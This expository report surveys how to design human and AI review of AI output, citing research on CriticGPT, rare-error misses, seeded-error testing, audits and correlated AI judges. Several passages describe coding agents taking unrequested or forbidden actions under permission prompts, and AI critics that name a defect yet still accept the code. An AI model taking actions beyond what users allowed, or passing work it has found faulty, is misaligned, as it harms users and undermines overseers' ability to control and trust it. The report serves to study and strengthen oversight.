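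People who were asked to rate the documents, a step meant to make them read more carefully, found the task more mentally demanding and judged the three smaller facts less accurately than people who did not rate them. Among people who worked through the steps, those who judged the smaller facts well also did better on the final decision (70% against 58%). Careful work on the steps may improve the final decision, or some people may simply be better at checking facts.

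The steps in this experiment took effort to check because participants had to read up to three retrieved documents for each one. For two of the claims, the documents did not contain enough information to settle one of the steps. A step that a reviewer can confirm from a single marked sentence might work better.

### AI critics

An AI critic comments on specific parts of a piece of work, and a person judges each comment. OpenAI built an influential early example, CriticGPT, to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers during training. CriticGPT quotes a line of code and explains what may be wrong with it (McAleese, Pokorny et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

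To train the critic, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the critic to produce critiques that would rank highly. Because the contractors knew where at least one bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it.

CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code by hand, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. Contractors also preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained errors ChatGPT had made on its own. But CriticGPT raised many more trivial or invented problems than people did.

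These two results are connected, since a critic that makes more comments is likely to find more real bugs and also to invent more. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by generating 28 possible critiques for each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest total of

quality score + (bonus × number of comments)

Suppose a critique with two comments has a quality score of 3.0, and one with five comments, some of them doubtful, scores 2.4. The short critique ranks higher if each comment earns a bonus of 0.1 (3.2 to 2.9), but the long one ranks higher if the bonus is 0.3 (3.9 to 3.6). The bonus works like the benefits office's threshold for raising a flag. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training.

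Contractors who worked with CriticGPT opened a form that already contained its comments. They often deleted comments but less often added any. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques written by people alone. The contractors therefore contributed mainly by removing false alarms, as caseworkers do when they review flags.

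CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated as flawless. When it reported a problem, people who rechecked the answer with its critique gave a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap overstates how much the critiques helped people notice problems, because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted a criticism that was wrong.

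Critics are now common in software companies, where developers spend 10% to 15% of their time reviewing code, according to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026). Newer critics can identify a defect and still accept the code, so a reviewer should see their comments as well as their verdicts. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested critics on patches (proposed code changes) that looked plausible but were wrong. One model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A person who read the comments would have had a chance to catch those 16, but a team that looked only at the verdicts would have missed them.

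Most of the false alarms in that study concerned behaviour that was also present in the official fix, so the AI had often described the code correctly but objected to something the project accepted. Developers report similar problems in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), where 32% blamed wrong comments on the AI's lack of unwritten project knowledge and 28% on relevant code or documents outside the change under review. In response, 55% gave the AI instructions specific to their project or team, and 46% gave it access to more code or documentation. These self-reports do not establish how well the remedies work.

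### Which design rules have support

The best-supported rule is to show the reviewer the evidence and make any conflict easy to see. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a route drawn on the maze worked but a written one did not, and Jain and colleagues found that selected quotes helped but a longer list of search results did not. In the benefits office, the reviewer would see the pay stub and the wage entry together, with both figures marked.

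When an item reaches a caseworker because the AI's confidence is low, the office should let the caseworker decide from the evidence, without seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. This rule comes from Jain's second and third rounds. Showing the verdict could help more than it harms when the AI is very likely to be right, but such items may not need a person at all.

The office should test a display on the items that the routing rule sends to people, and repeat the test as staff gain experience. Jain's results support both recommendations. *More Effort or a Different Model?* supports keeping critics' comments on work the AI passes. To limit the extra reading, the office could send a passed record to a caseworker only if a comment names a specific defect.

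Several popular rules have weaker support:

- **Explain every answer.** Most of the evidence in Romeo and Conti's review is against relying on this. One experiment they cite compared four kinds of explanation for a chemotherapy prescribing tool, and offering a variety did not help people recognise wrong recommendations.
- **Show the AI's reasoning step by step.** In the experiment by He and colleagues, this increased acceptance of wrong verdicts.
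- **Always show a confidence score.** It did not help in Jain's experiments, and in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues it added almost nothing on the statements sent to people.
- **Warn people that the AI can be wrong.** Jain's participants saw such warnings in several places and still over-relied on the fuller displays. Romeo and Conti cite a hiring experiment in which people who knew about possible errors checked more thoroughly, so a warning may help in some settings.
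- **Pay people to be accurate.** This reduced over-reliance in the mazes. In Jain's experiments, a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy did not. A maze shows its solution to anyone who looks hard enough, whereas someone checking a fact can try harder and still not find the answer.

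## Keeping human review alert and measuring what it catches

Even a good display helps little if the reviewer has stopped expecting errors, and reviewers have less reason to expect them when the AI is more accurate. A caseworker who checks 50 AI drafts a day will get five faulty ones if one draft in ten is wrong, but only about one a month if one in a thousand is wrong. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and most offices could not detect this from the records they keep.

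### Why people miss rare errors

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into a hospital's regular screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read the same 100 scans in one session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found seven, and at least one of them found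 each of the other eight. The radiologists knew the second session was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference. But people presumably try harder for real patients, which would have narrowed the gap between the two miss rates.

Much of the effect comes from people wanting more evidence before they report something. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people set a much higher threshold for reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in the threshold, so the average shift may be exaggerated. A higher threshold is often sensible, since a doubtful entry from an AI that is 99% accurate is probably correct. It becomes a problem when missing an error is much worse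 than taking a second look.

Attention may also lapse. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). The mammogram results are compatible with both explanations. The standard statistical model of such decisions predicts that false alarms would have fallen from 27% to about 10% if only the threshold had moved. They fell to 20%, although with 50 normal scans the gap could be due to chance.

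The effect does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rarer lesions, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. The rarity of a particular kind of target can also matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A caseworker who corrects typing slips every day could overlook a misapplied rule that turns up once a year.

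All of these experiments involved searching images. Comparing a wage entry with a pay stub requires less interpretation, so a shift in threshold should matter less there, but a caseworker's mind can still wander.

Having the person search first may help when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks, with no increase in false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the marks, few chose to see them.

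Adding reviewers has limited benefit when targets are rare, because rarity makes all of them more likely to miss a target. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that students looking for cancerous blood cells missed 51% of them when 10% of the images showed one. Majority votes did slightly worse than individuals, because voting makes a miss more likely once each person misses more than half the targets.

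### Checking time, workload and breaks

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a reviewer should spend on an AI draft. Suppose a defect takes *k* minutes to find on average and *R* minutes to repair, and costs *D* minutes if the reviewer misses it. The chance of finding it rises quickly at first and then levels off. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. If the AI is wrong with probability *q*, the best checking time is

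*k* × ln(*q* ÷ *q*₀), where *q*₀ = *k* ÷ (*D* − *R*)

With *k* at 5, *R* at 10 and *D* at 600, *q*₀ is about 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% are wrong, 4 minutes if 2% are, and no time if fewer than 0.85% are. In each of the first two cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect. Under these assumptions, a better AI saves time but does not reduce released errors until it is good enough to leave unchecked.

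In this model, too much trust leads reviewers to miss defects. If 10% of drafts are wrong but a reviewer believes that only 1% are, the reviewer would check each draft for less than a minute and release defects in 8.5% of all drafts. Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers but not on people.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 programmers working with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the provided tests, which the programmers knew covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

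Seeing the agent fail made the programmers more careful only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its tests, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true decline could be much smaller.

Evidence on long sessions is mixed. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser and colleagues had 22 airport screeners work at the X-ray screen for up to 60 minutes, instead of the 20 that European rules allow before a break or change of task. Detection stayed steady at low and average workloads, but at high workloads screeners sped up and caught fewer threats as time went on. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed mammograms from more than a million women and found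 no decline in cancer detection over a session. Managers should therefore monitor the size of the queue as well as the length of the session, since a break will not help much if people have to rush afterwards to catch up.

Too many approval requests can also lead people to abandon review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how AI agents used files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval. Some people do this to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

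### Loss of skill through disuse

A reviewer who relies on an AI every day may become worse at the work without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Budzyń and colleagues, which followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

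According to Sánchez, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these unassisted procedures in the first period and 22.4% in the second. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor did only about 40 unassisted procedures in each period, too few for any of them to detect a change of this size from their own results.

The study was not randomised, and changes in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop. The workload also grew, from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second (734 of them with AI), so doctors may have been less thorough because they were busier. Sánchez searched for other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI and found none. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which describes a later Norwegian trial, also calls the evidence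 on long-term effects scarce.

Skill loss would do the most harm in workflows that depend on an independent human answer, such as parallel checking. An office could have caseworkers handle a random share of records without the AI and track their accuracy on those records over time. This would give them practice and show whether their skill was declining.

### Measures that mislead

Many organisations track how often reviewers override the AI, but they can learn little from this figure, as the table shows. It compares two offices that each review 10,000 AI drafts and never change a correct one.

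| | Accurate AI, careful reviewer | Poor AI, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 100 | 900 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 90 | 90 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Errors released | 10 | 810 |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do object when they are reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

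Reviewers' own confidence is also a poor measure of what they catch. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who missed a defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

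Counting clicks or keystrokes could reward reviewers who miss defects. Programmers who caught a hidden defect spent 62% of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

Accuracy records have a different flaw, which statisticians call verification bias. The benefits office investigates only the records the AI flags, so every error it knows about is one the AI caught. Its files therefore show a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is 90%. Complaints would reveal only some of the missed errors, because households are more likely to report an underpayment than an overpayment.

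One of Anthropic's comparisons has a similar weakness. It covers only coding sessions that the company's safety system had already flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with human approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions where an AI approved the actions. If the safety system is more likely to flag one kind of session than the other, the comparison will be biased. Users also chose which kind of approval to use, and they may have chosen differently for risky work.

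### Planting known errors

*VITAL*, a framework for AI agents in drug development (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), argues that companies should test human review as part of the workflow. The most direct test is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the ordinary items a reviewer checks. If a caseworker catches 40 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. With 160 of 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. A test with ten or twenty seeded errors gives only a rough estimate for one person, so a small office should pool its reviewers' results.

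The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. If the same caseworkers caught 40 of 50 seeds and found 90 real errors, there were probably about 112 real errors in total, of which they missed about 22. Given the interval for the catch rate, they could have missed between about 11 and 44. Like capture-recapture, this estimate fails if the seeds are easier to find than the real errors.

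Airports have used seeded errors for more than two decades. In threat image projection, software adds an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners learn immediately that the threat was artificial, whether they reported it or missed it. The method gives managers a record of each screener's performance and shows screeners threats more often, which should reduce misses. Its effect on the detection of real threats is hard to measure because they are so rare.

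High scores on projected threats do not guarantee that screeners will catch real ones. A projected image may fit the bag badly, and screeners may come to recognise images from the library. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% in undercover tests at US airports, reported in 2015, when the airports had already used the method for years. Those tests covered whole checkpoints, including searches of passengers, so they do not measure X-ray screening alone.

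Planted errors can also differ from the serious errors in AI output. Workers in an experiment by Beck and colleagues caught most errors that looked like typing mistakes but missed most of those that required accounting knowledge. An office that planted only typing mistakes could therefore report a high catch rate while most of the AI's serious errors got through. It is better to plant real errors that earlier reviewers missed. Evans and colleagues, for example, included mammograms that other radiologists had once read as normal. The office also has to remove every planted error before it can affect a real case.

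Feedback on seeds can make reviewers more alert, but its effect depends on the mix of items it covers. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item was associated with a larger low-prevalence effect, probably because it mostly confirms that nothing was there. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect. The only one that improved detection gave people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

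Epping and colleagues ran a similar study with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. A fifth of the ordinary images showed a cancerous cell. People also labelled images with known answers, mixed in with the ordinary ones, and received feedback on those. When a fifth of the known images showed a cancerous cell, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the ordinary images. When half of the known images showed one, individuals missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

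Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped, because the researchers could correct the group's bias afterwards. In one set of labels, about three quarters of the images that the group rated 29% to 43% likely to be cancerous were cancerous. After the researchers used the known images to adjust such ratings upwards, groups of nine missed about 9% of cancerous cells, with about 3% false alarms, while groups who gave yes-or-no answers missed 28%. The participants were members of a labelling platform, and specialists may be less biased to begin with.

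Frequent seeding also changes the conditions under which reviewers are measured. If 10,000 drafts contain 10 real errors, adding 50 seeded errors makes errors six times as common, which may make reviewers more alert. The measured catch rate would then apply only while the office keeps seeding errors.

### Tests of human approval steps

Several recent experiments have planted errors to test whether people notice when an AI is about to do something wrong. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use its coding agent in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions, some of which broke the user's instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against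 AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent that sometimes went beyond what the user had requested.

Planting errors in AI ratings and in AI-written drafts has produced similar results. *EduPanel* (2026) planted wrong scores among an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

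| Experiment | Planted errors as a share of items | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 33% | 39% |
| *EduPanel* | 25% | 44% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, a prompt for every action | 39% | 60% |

Reviewers caught the smallest share of errors in the experiment where errors were rarest. The low-prevalence effect would predict this, but the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison. Errors were far more common in the other four experiments than they would be in ordinary work, so those catch rates may be too optimistic.

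Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but so could the fact that people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, but it did not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the classifier's advantage came from identifying dangerous commands more accurately and how much came from blocking more readily.

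A more informative approval prompt helps reviewers stop forbidden actions, but it also slows them down and leads them to block more legitimate ones. Hossain and colleagues compared a conventional request with one that displayed the user's original instructions, the exact action, and the combined effect of that action and earlier steps. With the fuller prompt, reviewers approved 24% of forbidden actions instead of 55%, and 86% of legitimate ones instead of 92%. Their median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. If these rates held in 10,000 requests of which 1% were forbidden, the fuller prompt would stop about 31 more forbidden actions and block about 580 more legitimate ones. A plain chronological log of the same facts gave most of the benefit, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

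Reducing the number of prompts did not help on its own. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the agent's unrequested actions were blocked 20 percentage points less often than when people were asked to approve every action. Participants had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved most of the unrequested actions when asked.

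People may also notice an error and leave it in place. The experts in *EduPanel* recorded disagreement with 44% of the planted errors. Yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings across all items with planted errors, hardly more than the 17% they revised where the AI was right. A test should therefore count an error as caught only if the final version is correct.

### Auditing the work that people passed

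Seeds measure how well reviewers catch errors put in front of them. To find out how many real errors get through, the office has to examine a random sample of items that nobody questioned. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* sampled items are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they are all correct, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Lijo notes that this value is about 3 ÷ *n* for small error rates.

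An audit that finds no errors in 300 items puts the error rate below about 1%, and an office needs about 1,500 error-free items to put it below 0.2%. The office can decide beforehand to allow one error, but it then needs 473 items instead of about 300 to show that the rate is below 1%. It should not keep adding items until the result looks good, because that approves bad systems too often.

Small audits leave a lot of uncertainty when errors are rare. The 9,330 cleared records contain 20 errors, so a sample of 300 would contain no errors about half the time. That result would still be compatible with as many as 93 errors among the cleared records. If a sample of 500 contained one error, the office would estimate about 19 errors among all the cleared records and a sensitivity of 90% for the AI, with a 95% interval from about 63% to nearly 100%.

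The auditor should not see the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. Knowing the outcome can also distort an audit. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, partly depending on whether the person rereading an old scan knows that the patient later had cancer. A blind second review keeps both earlier answers and hindsight from influencing the auditor. Mixing in records that the first reviewer changed prevents the auditor from assuming that every record in the sample has already passed.

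The auditor can miss errors too, especially in a sample where almost everything is correct. If tests with seeded errors show that the auditor catches 80% of errors, finding no errors in a sample of 300 puts the true error rate below about 1.25% instead of 1%. The office would have to audit about 375 records to bring that limit back to 1%.

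## When the AI is more accurate than the person who decides

Audits like these can also show whether the person's final judgement is more accurate than the AI's answers. In a yes-or-no task, an override is right exactly when the AI was wrong, so overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

### The override test

Suppose an AI is 95% accurate on 10,000 items and a person overrides it on 600 of them. If 240 of the overrides are right and 360 are wrong, accuracy falls to 93.8%:

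(9,500 + 240 − 360) ÷ 10,000 = 0.938

This person corrected nearly half of the AI's 500 errors and spoiled fewer than 4% of its correct answers. Because the AI gave 19 correct answers for every wrong one, the person still spoiled more answers than they corrected. If the AI were 99% accurate and the person corrected and spoiled answers at the same rates, their changes would lower accuracy to 95.7%.

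An office applying the test needs the right answers only for the items people overrode, because agreeing with the AI leaves accuracy unchanged. If an audit of 100 overrides found 40 right, the 95% interval would run from about 31% to just under 50%, which is fairly good evidence that the overrides lower accuracy. The result also depends on which items people see. The reviewer of flags in the benefits office passes easily, with 441 of 459 overrides right, because most of the AI's flags are false.

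The share of overrides that must be right changes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a missed error is twice as bad as a false alarm, which is roughly the weighting Moehring and colleagues inferred from radiologists' recommendations. Flagging an item the AI passed is then worthwhile if more than a third of such overrides are right, while dismissing an AI flag requires more than two thirds. In tasks with several possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, so the office should compare how many errors people corrected with how many correct answers they made wrong.

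### The case against a routine human last word

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The average result therefore showed no complementarity, which is when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone.

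The average combines two opposite effects. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was better alone (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

In one set of experiments, an AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. That was below the AI's own 73% because their wrong overrides outnumbered their right ones by about 4 per 100 reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

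Results varied widely between experiments, and most of the AI systems were simple by current standards. But the same researchers found a similar pattern with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, and the researchers' checks of the agents' work were small.

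Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) apply this pattern to medicine in the *JAMA* article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that language models already rival or outperform physicians at gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They conclude that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, having people correct its errors is likely to make the results worse.

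In one study described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. The article partly attributes the failure of human correction to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning it is more accurate.

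Comparisons like the o3 study show that an AI can beat physicians, but they don't test what happens when a physician corrects the AI. The evidence on that comes mainly from the 2024 meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physician-AI teams did no better than AI alone. In Everett's trial, the AI alone scored slightly higher than either group of clinicians using it. The projection for GPT-5.6 Sol in fact-checking is consistent with these results.

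Most of the medical evidence comes from simulations, as the article acknowledges. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a physician's reply to the article, adds that doing better on measurable steps does not always mean better care, and cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, where notes improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. Two of the article's four authors also have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

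### Why people gain so little from better advice

The radiology experiment by Moehring and colleagues (revised August 2026) offers a more precise explanation than aversion. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI, an image classifier published in 2019, used only the X-ray. The researchers measured accuracy against the average judgement of five chest specialists.

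The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve, because the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and less accurate when it was unsure. Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

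A model of how the radiologists updated their estimates suggests they made two mistakes. The first was giving the AI too little weight. They gave it a weight of 0.26 and their own view 0.88, when both should have been 1. As a result, evidence from the AI that should have multiplied their odds of disease by 6 multiplied them by only about 1.6. Underweighting the AI wastes information, but it could not on its own make the AI's predictions harmful.

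The harm came from doctors treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both relied on the same X-ray. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect and give an example. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. A single flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags mean an 83% chance. But if the doctor and the AI always react to the same shadow, the chance is still 6.5% after both flag the patient.

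Correlation neglect can make a person revise their judgment in the wrong direction. Suppose an AI gives a 30% probability for a disease that 10% of patients have. On its own, this prediction makes the disease more likely. But a radiologist who sees an obvious shadow might expect the AI to give 70%, in which case 30% makes the disease less likely than the shadow alone suggests. Moehring and colleagues estimate that the correct reading and the one that neglects correlation pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of assessments, and the AI's predictions made the radiologists less accurate in those. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not fix this.

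The researchers calculated who should decide each case, given how radiologists actually behaved. For one common finding, the best policy left nearly all cases to the AI if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. At very high costs, radiologists took part in 51% of cases but saw the AI's prediction in few of them. These shares are specific to this AI and these X-rays, but correlation neglect could arise wherever a person and an AI interpret the same evidence.

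### How overlap matters as AI improves

Amin and colleagues model what correlation neglect does as an AI gets better. The person and the AI each draw clues about an unknown quantity from a common pool. "Precision" measures how much information each has, and λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If *A* is the AI's precision and *T* is the total precision of the person, the AI and what everyone knew beforehand, the average squared error of a person who ignores the overlap is

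1/*T* + 2λ*A*/*T*²

The second term is the penalty for overlap. In the table, the person and the prior knowledge each have a precision of 1.

| AI's precision | Share of its clues the person has | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

In the first row, the weak AI mostly repeats what the person knows and makes the person less accurate. In the second, the AI adds enough new information that the pair is more accurate than either alone. In the third, the person still knows things the AI does not, but counting the shared clues twice reduces accuracy more than that knowledge improves it.

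In this model, an AI that keeps improving always ends up more accurate than the person and the AI together, unless people learn to allow for the overlap between their evidence and the AI's. The model assumes that people give the AI's evidence full weight, which the radiologists did not, and that the AI never malfunctions. Still, it gives another reason to have the person and the AI work from different evidence.

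### Reasons to keep a person

The clearest reason for a caseworker to override the AI is knowing a fact it was not given, because the radiology experiment measured the value of such facts directly. For example, the caseworker may know that an employer has closed or that a pay stub includes a one-off payment. An override based on such a fact has a good chance of being right even if the caseworker is generally less accurate than the AI.

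Malfunction is another reason. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites a review in which most radiology algorithms lost some accuracy on data from outside the original setting. Suppose the AI in the override example drops from 95% accuracy to 70%. A person who still corrects 48% of its errors and wrongly changes 3.8% of its correct answers would raise accuracy to about 82%.

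With this protection, the workflow gets 120 fewer answers right per 10,000 items while the AI works normally and about 1,175 more while it fails. On accuracy alone, including the person is worthwhile only if the AI fails this badly more than about 9% of the time. That threshold would be higher if people followed the failing AI, as many of Schlicker's participants did, or if monitoring would have caught the failure anyway.

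Some decisions depend on values and have no correct answer against which to measure accuracy. One is how much worse it is to wrongly cut a household's benefits than to overpay it. People can decide that when they set the AI's thresholds, without reviewing every case. Another is whether to excuse a late form after a death in the family, which may need a person each time because nobody can list every circumstance in advance. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the head of the American Medical Association told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop", partly because patients with chest pain would not want a language model to treat them, an objection that higher accuracy doesn't answer.

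People also need a way to contest a decision. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, but any whom the models misjudged had already been passed over by every firm. Appealing to a person gives them a remedy, and a person has to review only the disputed decisions.

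### AI checkers with the same blind spots

An office could replace the human reviewer with a second AI. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that some British business leaders already use one AI to check another. The second AI helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them. Models acting as judges also overrated weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake.

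Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. The number of independent votes that carry the same information is

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that no rule for choosing among models' answers can succeed on items where every model is wrong, so even a perfect rule could not have raised this panel's accuracy above 94.9%.

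Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found little benefit from the common precaution of choosing a checker from another company's family of models. They tested pairs of open models on true and false claims. In one comparison, based on the models' internal activity rather than their written answers, pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading that activity, the share rose slightly. It depended on each model's accuracy as well as on the correlation.

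Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. An office asks both models, in separate requests, about a claim and its opposite, such as "the wages match" and "the wages do not match". If both models accept both claims, they must have made a shared error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

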